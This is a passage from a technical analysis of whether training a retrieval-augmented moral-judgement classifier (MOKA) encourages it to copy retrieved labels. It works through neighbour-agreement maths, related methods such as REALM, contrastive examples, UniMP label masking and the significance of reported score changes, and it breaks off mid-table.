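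The argument against copying is that a model that copies is only as good as its nearest entry, which may have a bad label or a good label that doesn't fit the new case. Both sides have a point. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's bank contains ("telling a patient's family about his diagnosis", "morally wrong"), and a staff member asks about "telling a patient's parents about his diagnosis".

Here the model should follow the stored label, because the hospital has made a decision about this kind of case and nothing in the question is a reason to depart from it. A hospital elsewhere that expects families to share in medical decisions could change the label to "morally good" and get a different answer without retraining the model.

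If the question is instead about "telling a patient's parents about his diagnosis because he asked you to", the same entry may still be the closest, but the patient's consent removes the main objection. The table compares the right answers with those of a model that always copies.

| Question | Stored label | Right answer | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling his parents | morally wrong | morally wrong | morally wrong |
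| Telling his parents at his request | morally wrong | morally good | morally wrong |
| Telling his parents | morally good | morally good | morally good |
| Telling his parents at his request | morally good | morally good | morally good |

The copying model makes one mistake at the first hospital and none at the second, so results from the second alone would not reveal the copying. A useful test would change the stored label and check that the answer to the plain question changes while the answer about the patient's request stays the same. Most label-swapping tests count how many answers change. By that measure, a model that follows the label in both cases would appear more responsive to the bank, even though one of the changes is a mistake.

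This example also suggests that precedent doesn't justify copying labels automatically. The hospital's decision should apply to cases that share its relevant features, so the model has to check for those features before it applies the label. Feng and colleagues would have experts identify them, and consent would be an obvious one here. The hospital could then add a case in which the patient consents, and even a model that copies labels would probably answer correctly.

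Adding cases works well for a few important exceptions, but it can't cover every combination of features. Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. Eventually the closest entry will differ from the question in a way that matters, and the model will have to detect the difference.

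## Why training with retrieved labels rewards copying

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the correct answers more probable. If the retrieved labels usually match the correct answer, copying them does this too, and copying is probably easier to learn than comparing scenarios. How strongly training rewards copying depends mainly on *neighbour agreement*, the share of retrieved examples whose label matches the input's correct label.

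### How often a copied label is right

Suppose there are two equally common labels, "morally good" and "morally wrong", and each retrieved example shares the input's label with probability $q$. Suppose also that the neighbours' errors are independent, so one misleading label doesn't make another more likely. A model that copies a single retrieved label is right with probability $q$. A model that copies the majority label of three is right if all three match the input's label or if exactly two do:

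$$P(\text{majority right})=q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

Voting is correct about 94% of the time when $q=0.85$ and about 65% of the time when $q=0.6$. It beats copying one label by $q(1-q)(2q-1)$, which is positive whenever $q$ is between 0.5 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues don't report neighbour agreement for any of MOKA's banks, though it would be easy to calculate by searching each bank with its own scenarios and counting the matching labels among the other entries retrieved. The value of 0.85 is realistic for some tasks, since the closest example had the right label for 85.4% of the banking requests that Milios and colleagues tested. Agreement could easily be lower for moral scenarios.

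### What is left to learn from the scenarios

Developers usually train classifiers with *cross-entropy loss*, which is $-\ln P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 when the model is certain and right, and 0.693 when it gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5.

Consider a model that makes the best possible use of the three retrieved labels but ignores the scenarios. With $q=0.85$, it should give a unanimous label a probability of

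$$\frac{0.85^3}{0.85^3+0.15^3}\approx0.995$$

If the labels split two to one, the same calculation gives the majority label a probability of 0.85. The last column of the table shows $1-P(y)$, which measures how strongly each case pushes the model to raise its score for the correct label.

| Retrieved labels that match | Share of inputs | $P(y)$ | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 61.4% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
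| Two | 32.5% | 0.850 | 0.163 | 0.150 |
| One | 5.7% | 0.150 | 1.897 | 0.850 |
| None | 0.3% | 0.005 | 5.209 | 0.995 |

Counting labels reduces the average loss from 0.693 to 0.183, a 74% drop. With $q=0.6$, it would reduce the loss by only 8%, so the model would have much more loss left to reduce by reading the scenarios.

Suppose the scenarios contain a clue that always indicates the right answer. Before the model has learned anything, the average push towards using that clue is 0.5. Once the model counts labels well, the average push is 0.104, about a fifth as strong, so the model still learns from the scenarios, but more slowly.

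Inputs whose retrieved labels are mostly wrong make up 6% of all inputs but 69% of the remaining loss. A model could reduce this loss by comparing scenarios or by memorising the exceptions in its weights. A bank the size of MOKA's justice bank would have about 1,300 exceptions.

This argument assumes that the model first learns to count labels. That seems likely when the retrieved labels are also the possible answers, as in MOKA's pre-training on its banks, because one simple rule then works for almost every input. But the calculation shows only an incentive to copy, so it doesn't establish that MOKA copies labels.

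### When the neighbours' errors are correlated

In practice, the errors won't be independent, because scenarios that resemble the input often resemble one another. For "helping a friend spread fake news", a search might return three harmless ways of helping a friend, all labelled "morally good".

In the extreme case, the three labels always agree. The majority is then right 85% of the time, no better than one label, and the model should give a unanimous label a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.995. The average loss is 0.423, so counting labels removes only 39% of the original loss. If the labels are identical copies in a share $\rho$ of cases and independent otherwise, the majority is right with probability

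$$\rho q+(1-\rho)\left(q^3+3q^2(1-q)\right)$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and $q=0.85$, that is about 89%.

Correlation between label errors therefore weakens the incentive to copy, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to fix. With independent errors, at least one of the three labels is right for 99.7% of inputs, so a model could often succeed by finding the most relevant scenario. If the labels always agree, all three are wrong for 15% of inputs, and the model would have to recognise that none of the examples applies and make its own judgement in those cases.

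Retrieving near-duplicates with opposite labels can reward a different shortcut. If the search always returned the rest of a justice group from ETHICS, the correct label would always be the one that appears only once. A model trained this way could get every answer right by copying that label, without reading the explanations.

### Retrieving the input's own entry

The incentive is strongest when a training input comes from the same bank that the model searches. The input's own entry is then a candidate for retrieval, along with the correct label. A model can get every such case right by finding the identical text and copying its label. Even a majority vote improves, because it now fails only if both of the other labels are wrong:

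$$1-(1-q)^2$$

This gives 98% for $q=0.85$ and 84% for $q=0.6$. A new input has no entry of its own in the bank, so the model would lose this help after training.

With cosine similarity, a text identical to the input always gets the highest possible score. MOKA's dot product doesn't guarantee this, because longer vectors can score higher. In the earlier worked example, "discussing the news with a friend" has the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and scores 0.38 against itself. Three other scenarios score between 0.39 and 0.56, so a top-three search would miss the input's own entry. In a real bank, that entry would usually be among the top three unless the vectors varied greatly in length.

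Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) dealt with a similar problem in *REALM*, a system that retrieves documents while it learns to fill in hidden words. For example, it might have to restore "pound" in a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom. Unlike MOKA, REALM also trains its search, using the formula

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the sentence with words hidden, $y$ is the hidden text and $z$ is a document. The search gives each document a probability $p(z\mid x)$, and training changes that document's search score in proportion to

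$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

Training raises a document's score if the document makes the hidden text more probable than the retrieved documents do on average. If the training sentence came from a document in the store, that document contains the full sentence, so the model can copy the hidden text from it. Guu and colleagues explain that if this happens too often, the search learns to look for exact string matches and misses other kinds of relevance. They therefore exclude the source document during pre-training.

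Suppose the source document has a retrieval probability of 0.1 and gives the answer a probability of 1. A useful document also has a retrieval probability of 0.1 but gives the answer a probability of 0.5. The rest of the store gives it 0.1. Then $p(y\mid x)$ is 0.23, and $r(z)$ is 0.33 for the source and 0.12 for the useful document. Excluding the source raises the useful document's $r(z)$ to 0.27.

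REALM can also fail in the opposite way, by learning to ignore the documents it retrieves. This can happen because the search may return unrelated documents early in training. Once the model ignores them, the search gets no useful signal and can't improve. To avoid this, Guu and colleagues first train the search on an easier task, finding the document that a sentence came from.

REALM retrieves ordinary text, but *Training Data is More Valuable than You Think* (2022) describes REINA, a method closer to MOKA. For tasks such as summarisation and translation, REINA retrieves labelled examples from the training data and adds them to the input. During training, REINA removes the input itself from the search results "to avoid data leakage".

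Zhang and colleagues pre-train MOKA on each bank and retrieve from the same bank, but their paper doesn't mention excluding each input's own entry. They may have done so without reporting it. Their public repository doesn't show whether they did, since it still lacked the model code in April 2024. When they fine-tune MOKA on news, an input can't retrieve its own entry, because the news passages are not in the banks.

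Removing exact matches might not be enough for the Norm Bank. A search for "eating pizza" could still return the variant "ate pizza", with the same label. Developers would need to remove every variant of an entry, or keep all its variants together as either training inputs or stored examples.

### Training on random, similar and contrastive examples

Malu and colleagues tested how the choice of examples in training affects copying. They wanted a model that could use new labelled examples without further training but still do well when no stored example was close. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which includes no examples, with three ways of adding them:

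- **Random:** The examples have no particular relation to the input.
- **Similar:** All the examples are the closest ones available, as in MOKA.
- **Contrastive:** Half of the training inputs get random examples, a quarter get similar ones, and a quarter get one similar example among random ones. For about a tenth of the inputs, the researchers also add a paraphrase of the input with its correct answer.

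They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Mistral and two versions of Llama. The main task was translation from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, with up to five examples per input. They tested each model in each language on a general test set and on one from a specialised field such as law or religion, which makes 32 combinations. They also tested the models on turning questions into database queries, using 11 databases, and on converting requests in Spanish, German and French into a formal representation.

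The translation results depended on how close the nearest example was to the test input.

| Training examples | No close example at test | Very close example at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better than the original model | Worse than the original model in almost all 32 combinations |
| Random | Better than training on similar examples | Worse than training with no examples |
| Similar | Worst of the fine-tuned models | Usually worse than the original model |
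| Contrastive | Competitive with the best | Among the best |

Models trained with random examples learned to ignore even a very useful one, and models trained with similar examples did worse when nothing relevant was available. Similar examples did not cause this problem in the database task, but the pool of training examples there was small, so the closest ones were often not very similar.

Removing the paraphrases from the contrastive mixture made the models worse on inputs with very close examples, and removing the real similar examples made them worse on inputs with moderately close ones. Varying the proportion of either between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference.

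### Measuring copying during training

Malu and colleagues also followed three scores as training progressed. Two come from the tests described in the background section, for learning in the weights and for blind copying. The third, for learning from context, uses a paraphrase of the input, with its correct translation, placed among random examples. If $\hat y$ is the model's output and $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two inputs, it is the average over test inputs of

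$$\frac{\sum_j \kappa(x,x_j)\,\text{sim}(\hat y,y_j)}{\sum_j \kappa(x,x_j)}$$

This is high when the output resembles the translations attached to the most similar examples. The copying score uses the same examples with their translations shuffled. If $i^*$ is the position of the paraphrase, it is the average of

$$\max_{i\neq i^*}\text{sim}(\hat y,y_i)$$

It is high when the output shares wording with a translation attached to another example, so it detects text that the model has copied from the prompt.

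Models trained with random examples learned more in their weights as training went on, but their ability to learn from context steadily fell. Models trained with similar examples kept that ability but learned less in their weights, and they copied more than models trained with random or contrastive examples. Contrastive training preserved learning from context and scored only slightly below random training on learning in the weights.

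A model that ignores the examples and translates well also gains points on the copying score, because the shuffled prompt still contains the correct translation, attached to the wrong sentence. This probably doesn't explain the difference between the training methods, because the models trained on similar examples copied more despite learning less in their weights. Malu and colleagues graph the scores for many combinations and caution that the increase in copying may not be consistent on real data. Many inputs have no close neighbours, so even a set of the closest examples is often mixed.

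None of the main tasks involves choosing from a few labels. Copying one of two moral labels will often give the right answer by luck, which almost never happens when a model copies the translation of a different sentence. The incentive to copy should therefore be stronger with moral labels, but somebody would need to repeat the experiment with them to find out.

### How contrastive examples work

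Malu and colleagues explain their results with a very small model that predicts a number. It combines its own prediction $\hat f(x)$, the label $y_i$ of each of $k$ examples, and the average label $\bar y$:

$$\hat y=a_*\hat f(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i y_i+a_{k+1}\bar y$$

The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to

$$1,\qquad e^{\theta_1 x_i\cdot x+\theta_2},\qquad e^{\theta_3\sum_j x_j\cdot x+\theta_2}$$

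for the model's own prediction, each example and the average label, in that order. Training sets the three parameters. $\theta_1$ controls how much an example's similarity to the input matters, $\theta_2$ controls how much the model trusts examples in general, and $\theta_3$ controls how much their combined similarity matters.

If every example retrieved during training is unrelated to the input, the model does best by making $\theta_2$ very negative, so that it ignores the examples. If every example is similar to the input, the model can do well by making $\theta_2$ large and averaging the examples' labels. With three examples, $\theta_2=6$ and the other parameters at zero, the model's own prediction gets less than 0.1% of the weight, even when the examples are irrelevant.

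Training on a mixture of all-random and all-similar sets is still not enough. The model can learn to use either all the labels in a set or none of them, so it may average all the labels when only one example is relevant. Placing one similar example among unrelated ones penalises this averaging. The model then has to make $\theta_1$ large and $\theta_2$ negative, so that an example counts only if it is similar enough.

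For instance, with $\theta_1=12$, $\theta_2=-6$ and $\theta_3=0$, an example with a similarity of 1 gets over 99% of the weight if the other two are unrelated. If all three are unrelated, the model's own prediction gets 99%. An example with a similarity of 0.5 shares the weight about equally with the model's own prediction.

However, this solution still copies the label of a very similar example. Malu and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar answers:

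$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $f$ gives the correct answer and $L$ is a fixed number. That is reasonable for paraphrases in translation, but a moral verdict can reverse when a single letter changes, as when "shame" becomes "shave". For moral examples, their method may be only a partial fix, because it could stop a model from copying irrelevant labels and still teach it to rely on the example with the closest wording.

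### A moral version

A moral version would need close scenarios with opposite labels as well as ones with the same label. In the invented sets below, the input is "helping a friend spread fake news", the correct answer is "morally wrong", and each set lists the closest wording first.

| Kind of set | Retrieved examples | Closest label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant match | "helping a friend spread a made-up story": wrong; "watering a neighbour's plants": good; "thanking a bus driver": good | right | wrong |
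| Opposed close match | "helping a friend spread good news": good; "spreading a false rumour": wrong; "cheating in an exam": wrong | wrong | right |
| All relevant | "helping a friend spread a made-up story": wrong; "helping a friend post a fake report": wrong; "spreading a false rumour": wrong | right | right |
| All unrelated | "watering a neighbour's plants": good; "thanking a bus driver": good; "kicking a dog": wrong | wrong | wrong |

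If these four kinds of set were equally common, copying either the closest label or the majority label would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two labels. The developer would have to keep the kinds balanced for each correct answer, or the model might learn another pattern in the labels.

The set with one relevant match matters because the model should still follow a precedent that applies. If close matches always had the opposite label, the model could learn to reverse their labels. The unrelated set gives the model practice at judging without relevant examples from the bank.

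Making these sets would take more care than making paraphrases for translation. Malu and colleagues used a language model to write their paraphrases, and found that their results held up when two other models did the paraphrasing. A paraphrased sentence can usually keep its translation, but a small change to a moral scenario may require a new label, so people would need to check the labels. The opposed groups in ETHICS would be a good place to start, because annotators have already labelled them. A developer would still have to mix in other kinds of examples, so that the model couldn't just learn the pattern of the groups.

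## Masking a retrieved label during pre-training

Zhang and colleagues use retrieved label masking, or RLM, to discourage label copying during MOKA's pre-training. The input is a scenario from one of the banks, and the main answer is that scenario's own label. For each input, training works like this:

1. The search finds the most similar scenarios in the same bank, leaving out the input's own entry.
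2. The training program joins three of these scenarios and their labels to the input.
3. It picks one of the three at random and replaces its label with a mask, a marker that stands for missing text.
4. The model predicts the hidden label from the rest of the text.
5. The model also predicts the main answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make both correct labels more probable.

In a footnote to the first version of the paper, from November 2023, Zhang and colleagues say they leave out the input's own entry, so MOKA can't find the answer by retrieving an identical text. The 2024 conference version doesn't mention this precaution.

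### The loss and its missing details

Zhang and colleagues describe RLM in words and give no equation. Their description suggests a loss with two parts. Let $j$ be the position of the example whose label is hidden, $\ell_{(j)}$ that label, $\tilde{x}_{-j}$ the joined text without it, and $y$ the main answer. Then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln P(y\mid\tilde{x}_{-j})-\lambda\ln P(\ell_{(j)}\mid\tilde{x}_{-j})$$

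The first term trains the main answer and the second trains the hidden label. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Zhang and colleagues don't report its value, but $\lambda=1$ is a reasonable guess, because they add the parts of the loss without weighting them when they fine-tune MOKA on news.

The equation also assumes that the model predicts both labels from the same masked text. It could instead predict the main answer from a complete copy of the text, with all three labels visible, which would make copying easier.

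It is also unclear whether the encoder or the decoder predicts the masked label. Masked language modelling is best known from encoder-only models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the encoder's embedding at the masked position. Flan-T5 also has a decoder, and models in the T5 family usually learn to fill gaps by generating the missing text with the decoder. Zhang and colleagues say that RLM trains the encoder to work out the label, which suggests a prediction made directly from the encoder. But training on the decoder's errors also updates the encoder's parameters, so their description fits either method.

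The order in which the model writes the main answer and the hidden label could affect how easily it can predict the hidden label by copying. During training, a decoder normally receives the correct version of the preceding text, even if its own predictions were wrong. If the main answer came first, the model would see the correct answer before predicting the hidden label, and repeating it would be right whenever the two matched.

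The length of the mask could also reveal something about the label. If the program used one mask for each token, "amoral" and "morally good" might leave gaps of different lengths. A single mask for the whole label would avoid this.

The code would settle these questions, but Zhang and colleagues had not yet added it to their public repository in late April 2024.

### An example from the deontology bank

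Suppose the input is a supposed duty of a teacher, and the search returns two other duties from the same ETHICS group along with the fireman from MOKA's published sample. The scenarios are real, with their openings shortened, but the search result is invented. Before masking, the model would read:

> As a teacher, I should give feedback to my students: morally reasonable. As a teacher, I should cook dinner for my students: morally unreasonable. As a fireman, I should light a lot of matches: morally unreasonable. Input: As a teacher, I should let students cheat on their tests.

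If the program hides the first label, the text becomes:

> As a teacher, I should give feedback to my students: \_\_\_\_. As a teacher, I should cook dinner for my students: morally unreasonable. As a fireman, I should light a lot of matches: morally unreasonable. Input: As a teacher, I should let students cheat on their tests.

The model still has the scenario about feedback, two complete examples and the input. Both visible labels are "morally unreasonable", which is wrong for the blank, so the model has to use what it has learned about teachers and feedback to fill it correctly. But the main answer is "morally unreasonable", so the model can still get that right by copying either visible label.

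The outcome depends on which label the program hides. The table shows how a model would do if it only counted the visible labels and guessed when they were tied.

| Scenario with the hidden label | Visible labels | Hidden label | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback | both unreasonable | wrong | right |
| Cooking dinner | one of each | right half the time | right half the time |
| Lighting matches | one of each | right half the time | right half the time |

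On average, this model would restore the hidden label a third of the time and get the main answer right two thirds of the time. If no label were hidden, it would always get the main answer right.

### Does masking make the model read the scenarios?

Zhang and colleagues use RLM to make the model connect a scenario with its label. The model can't copy a hidden label, so they expect this practice to stop it from answering by repeating retrieved labels. The argument is sound for the hidden label, but two other labels are still visible, and the model can use them for both predictions.

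A language model that ignores the scenarios can still guess the hidden label by counting the visible ones. It guesses the label they share, or picks at random if they differ. The accuracy of this strategy follows from the earlier two-label model of neighbour agreement, in which each retrieved label independently matches the main answer with probability $q$.

| Visible labels | Probability | Chance of guessing the hidden label |
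|---|---|---|
| Both match the main answer | $q^2$ | $q$ |
| Neither matches | $(1-q)^2$ | $1-q$ |
| One matches | $2q(1-q)$ | $\tfrac12$ |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

$$P(\text{hidden label right})=q^3+(1-q)^3+q(1-q)=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

For $q=0.85$, this is $0.614+0.003+0.128$, or about 75%. For $q=0.6$, it is $0.216+0.064+0.240$, or 52%, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

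Counting works better for the main answer. With two labels visible, it is right with probability $q^2+q(1-q)=q$, so hiding one label reduces a majority vote to the accuracy of copying a single label. The next table also shows how much of the cross-entropy loss a model could remove by using the visible labels as well as possible without reading any scenarios.

| Prediction | Right by counting, $q=0.85$ | Loss removed, $q=0.85$ | Right by counting, $q=0.6$ | Loss removed, $q=0.6$ |
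|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer, three labels visible | 94% | 74% | 65% | 8% |
| Main answer, two labels visible | 85% | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| Hidden label, two labels visible | 75% | 25% | 52% | 0.2% |

At $q=0.6$, a model can make real progress on the hidden label only by reading, but copying the main answer also helps little at that level, so there is less of a problem to fix. At $q=0.85$, where copying helps more, counting restores three out of four hidden labels. Masking still encourages reading there, though it doesn't require it, because counting leaves three quarters of the loss on the hidden label for the model to reduce by other means.

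Correlated labels weaken masking further. If the three retrieved labels were identical in half of all cases and independent otherwise, counting the visible labels would restore the hidden one 87% of the time at $q=0.85$. If they were always identical, the model could fill every blank this way without reading a scenario.

Masking does help against the shortcut of choosing the label that appears only once, which works when the search returns the rest of a justice group from ETHICS. With one label hidden at random, the shortcut would reveal the answer only when the visible labels agreed, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the model would have to guess, so its accuracy would fall from 100% to 67%.

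### What the 60% figure implies

In another footnote to the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues report that retrieved labels matched the correct output 60% of the time during pre-training. They don't say which banks this figure covers, or whether they counted labels one by one. The conference version leaves the figure out.

If they counted each label separately, which is the more natural reading, $q$ is 0.6. If they counted only cases where all three labels matched, $q$ would be about 0.84 under the independence assumption, and copying would help the model far more.

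The incentive to copy depends on how many labels a bank has. With two equally common labels, copying one retrieved label is right 60% of the time, and a blind guess is right 50% of the time. MOKA's largest label set has eleven labels, the ten virtues and vices plus "amoral". If those were equally common, a blind guess would be right 9% of the time, so a 60% match rate would give a much stronger incentive to copy.

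Suppose also that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other ten. Choosing the most common of three visible labels would give the right main answer about 73% of the time. Hiding one label would lower this to 60%, and a model could correctly predict the hidden label from the other two only 38% of the time. Masking should therefore discourage copying more in a bank with many labels than in one with two, if agreement is similar. Real labels are unevenly distributed, so a model might also do well by predicting the most common ones.

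### Ways to learn the task without losing the habit

A model could also restore a hidden label from memory, because every stored scenario is also a training input with its label as the correct answer. To rule this out, a developer could keep some stored scenarios out of the training inputs and check how well the model restores their labels.

Predicting the masked label is almost the same task as giving the main answer, because in both cases the model labels a scenario given other labelled scenarios. The main difference is that the search chose those other scenarios for their similarity to the input, not to the scenario with the masked label. Their labels are therefore a less reliable guide to the masked one, so counting them works less well than it does for the main answer.

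This similarity is the best reason to hope that the practice carries over. Both predictions use the same encoder, and an encoder that has learned to work out labels from scenarios can pass that information to the decoder. But the mask also marks which label the model has to restore, so the model could learn to read the scenario next to a mask and keep counting labels for the main answer. Yang and colleagues' experiments give some reason for caution, since practice at applying definitions in one kind of exercise did not change how much the model copied in another.

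Any benefit from masking also has to last through fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues train MOKA on news, all three retrieved labels are visible and the loss has no term for hidden ones. Fine-tuning discourages outright copying when the bank's labels aren't possible answers, but with Social Chemistry's foundation bank, where they are, it could lead the model to copy again.

A stricter version of RLM could hide all three labels for some inputs, so that the model has no retrieved labels to copy for the main answer. The model would still need other inputs with visible labels to learn to use a relevant precedent. Contrastive examples also discourage copying, by making the visible labels less reliable.

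### Hiding the seed word in dictionary sentences

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter form of masking elsewhere in MOKA's pre-training. To teach the model about moral language, they collected more than 330,000 example sentences from online dictionaries. They found each sentence by searching for a moral word, the *seed word*, and gave the sentence that word's moral label. One sentence describes Napoleon's reluctance to "oppose the movement in favor of unity". Its label is subversion, because the seed word is "oppose".

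A model could predict these labels perfectly by memorising which word goes with which morality. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues always hide the seed word when they train the model to predict the sentence's morality. They say in the first version of the paper that hiding it only some of the time gave worse results, but they don't report the scores.

Other moral words can still reveal the answer. A sentence about first aid labelled harm contains "victim", "wound" and "injured", all of which the dictionaries of moral language associate with harm, so hiding any one of them leaves the other two. But in the Napoleon sentence, the remaining moral word is "unity", which the dictionaries associate with loyalty, so a model that relied on it would get the answer wrong. Similarly, a hidden retrieved label is easy to predict when the remaining labels agree with it and hard when they suggest a different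 one.

Seed-word masking hides the word that determines a sentence's label, which would otherwise make the prediction trivial. RLM hides one of three clues to the main answer and adds a second prediction. Hiding every retrieved label whenever the model predicts the main answer would be closest to seed-word masking, but it would also remove the information that retrieval is supposed to provide.

### Hiding labels in graphs

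Researchers who work with graphs had already used masking to train a model that receives labels as input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them. The nodes might be research papers and the links citations, and the task might be to predict each paper's topic when only some topics are known. *Masked Label Prediction* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes UniMP, a system that predicts a node's label using the known labels of other nodes as well as descriptions of the nodes themselves.

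In UniMP, each labelled node carries its label in its own embedding. If the training task were to predict that label, the model could just read it off, and it would then fail on nodes without labels. Shi and colleagues therefore hide a random share of the known labels at each training step and train the model to predict only those:

$$\max_\theta\sum_{i\in H}\ln p_\theta(y_i\mid X,A,Y_{\text{visible}})$$

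Here $H$ is the set of nodes with hidden labels, $X$ describes the nodes, $A$ records the links, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. UniMP uses all the known labels when it predicts labels for new nodes. Shi and colleagues hid 37.5% of the labels in two datasets and 50% in a third, which is similar to MOKA's one in three. When they varied the share in one dataset, hiding about 37.5% worked best.

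UniMP's masking only partly resembles RLM. It stops a node from reading its own label, a problem that MOKA avoids by removing the input's own entry from the search results. Shi and colleagues still want the model to rely on neighbours' labels, because linked nodes often belong to the same category.

Their results show how much a model trained with masking can rely on other labels. The table gives the accuracy of sorting 2.4 million products into 47 categories and about 169,000 papers into 40 topics. The first row comes from a simple network that processes one node at a time, and the other rows come from the network used in UniMP.

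| Information the model receives | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own description | 61.1% | 57.7% |
| Links and known labels | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| Descriptions and links | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Descriptions, links and known labels | 82.6% | 73.1% |

In the second row, the model is given no node descriptions. It predicts hidden labels from the visible ones and still does much better than a network given only the node's own description. The equivalent for MOKA would be to predict a hidden moral label without any scenarios. Training a model to fill in missing labels can therefore teach it to use neighbouring labels very effectively, which is close to the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues want.

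Shi and colleagues also found that a model can come to depend on visible labels. When they gave the trained model far fewer labels at test time, its accuracy on papers fell below 70%, compared with about 72% for a baseline. A developer could test MOKA for the same dependence by removing the retrieved labels but keeping the scenarios, then comparing the result with that of a model trained without labels.

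However, giving UniMP extra known labels at test time, without retraining, raised its accuracy from 82.6% to 83.1% on products and from 73.1% to 73.8% on papers. Developers of moral banks similarly want to change a model's answers by adding examples, so a training method that made the model ignore labels altogether would not suit them.

### Which models can use masking

RLM changes a model's parameters, so a developer can't add it to a model that is available only through prompts. Training a model of MOKA's size takes fairly little compute. Zhang and colleagues trained each version on a single graphics processor in one to three days.

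They say their framework would also work with other kinds of language model, but the masking might need changes. Many current models read only from left to right, so a prediction made at a blank in the middle of the text can't use anything that comes later. The developer could instead ask the model to write the missing label after it has read the whole text. This would also make RLM possible through a fine-tuning service that accepts only pairs of prompts and answers.

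A left-to-right model trained on every token of the joined text already gets some of the practice that masking provides, because it has to predict each retrieved label from the scenario before it and any earlier examples. However, developers often train only on the final answer, which doesn't give the model this practice.

Without training the model further, a developer can still replace a label in the prompt with a blank and ask the model to fill it in. Comparing its answers when the other labels match the hidden one with its answers when they don't would show how much the model relies on those labels, but this test wouldn't change how the model behaves.

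## What the published tests of masking show

Zhang and colleagues tested RLM by pre-training two versions of MOKA on each of the seven banks, one with label masking and one without, and fine-tuning both on the same news tasks. Masking raised some scores and lowered others, usually by less than a point. The comparison measures how well each version did the tasks, but not how often it copied a label.

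### Scores with and without masking

Two of the tasks also appear in the earlier results. In *foundation prediction*, the model chooses among the five foundations, and in *morality inference*, it chooses among the ten virtues and vices. In *trigger detection*, the model must find the word that best expresses each moral event in a sentence, such as "invalidated" in the example of the court ruling.

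The news test set has 90 articles from the second half of 2022, with 876 moral events. The model's fine-tuning articles date from 2012 to 2021, so they couldn't have included the same stories. The eMFD test set has 96 articles and 4,513 events. Zhang and colleagues could use it only for foundation prediction, because its annotators didn't record the other details.

The table gives each score without masking, then with masking. Every score is the average of five runs, and none of these versions includes the memory of moral words. Zhang and colleagues don't report the figures in the last two rows, which are calculated from theirs.

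| Bank | Foundations, news | Foundations, eMFD | Triggers, news | Virtues and vices, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, moral agreement | 62.5 → 63.2 | 30.0 → 30.3 | 46.6 → 47.6 | 55.9 → 56.3 |
| Delphi, moral judgement | 63.7 → 62.3 | 30.4 → 30.1 | 47.0 → 47.4 | 57.5 → 55.6 |
| ETHICS, deontology | 62.5 → 62.2 | 30.5 → 30.4 | 46.1 → 47.2 | 54.8 → 56.0 |
| ETHICS, justice | 62.5 → 62.4 | 30.4 → 31.8 | 46.6 → 46.9 | 54.7 → 55.2 |
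| Social Chemistry, judgement | 63.6 → 62.9 | 30.0 → 30.7 | 47.1 → 47.2 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Social Chemistry, foundation | 62.2 → 64.1 | 32.4 → 32.5 | 46.7 → 47.5 | 56.5 → 56.0 |
| Social Chemistry, morality | 62.7 → 63.3 | 30.0 → 32.5 | 46.8 → 47.2 | 56.3 → 55.5 |
| Average change | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Banks up / down | 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 | 7 / 0 | 3 / 4 |

The foundation and morality scores are weighted F1. Zhang and colleagues describe the trigger score as F1 in their text but label its column "EM", for exact match.

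Trigger detection is the only one of the four that masking improved with every bank. The gain is small, equivalent to finding about five more of the 876 triggers.

### How much could be chance

Without the spread between the five runs behind each average, we can't tell directly which changes are larger than chance would produce. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of

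$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx0.63\,\sigma$$

A change must exceed about $1.24\,\sigma$ to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If $\sigma=0.5$ points, 13 of the 28 changes in the table are significant. If $\sigma=1$ point, only five are. Even if masking did nothing, we would expect one or two of the 28 to be significant by chance.

The changes in two of the columns look a lot like chance. For foundations in the news data, masking lowered scores most for the two banks that scored highest without it, and raised them most for the bank that scored lowest. For virtues and vices, the highest-scoring bank's score fell by 1.9 points and the two lowest scores rose. A high score is often partly luck, which a second set of runs is unlikely to repeat, so we would expect this pattern even if masking had no effect.

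The variation between banks gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the average changes. Treating the seven changes in a column as independent measurements, the 95% confidence interval for trigger detection is 0.2 to 0.9 points, which excludes zero. The other three intervals all include it:

- −0.9 to 1.1 for foundations in the news data
- −0.3 to 1.6 for foundations in eMFD
- −1.2 to 0.7 for virtues and vices

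These intervals are probably too narrow, because most of the banks share material from Social Chemistry and the measurements therefore aren't fully independent. All seven comparisons for triggers also use the same 90 articles, which cover only 30 news stories, so a quirk of those stories could shift the results for every bank in the same direction.

Masking probably helps a little with trigger detection on this test set. For the other tasks, the results are compatible with no effect, a small benefit or a small harm.

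### Banks whose labels are possible answers

If masking works by preventing label copying, it should help most where a model could give a retrieved label as its answer. In the news tasks, the labels in Social Chemistry's foundation bank exactly match the possible answers in foundation prediction, and the labels in its morality bank exactly match those in morality inference. The table shows how F1 changes with masking, with exact matches in bold.

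| Bank | Foundations, news | Foundations, eMFD | Virtues and vices, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, foundation | **+1.9** | **+0.1** | −0.5 |
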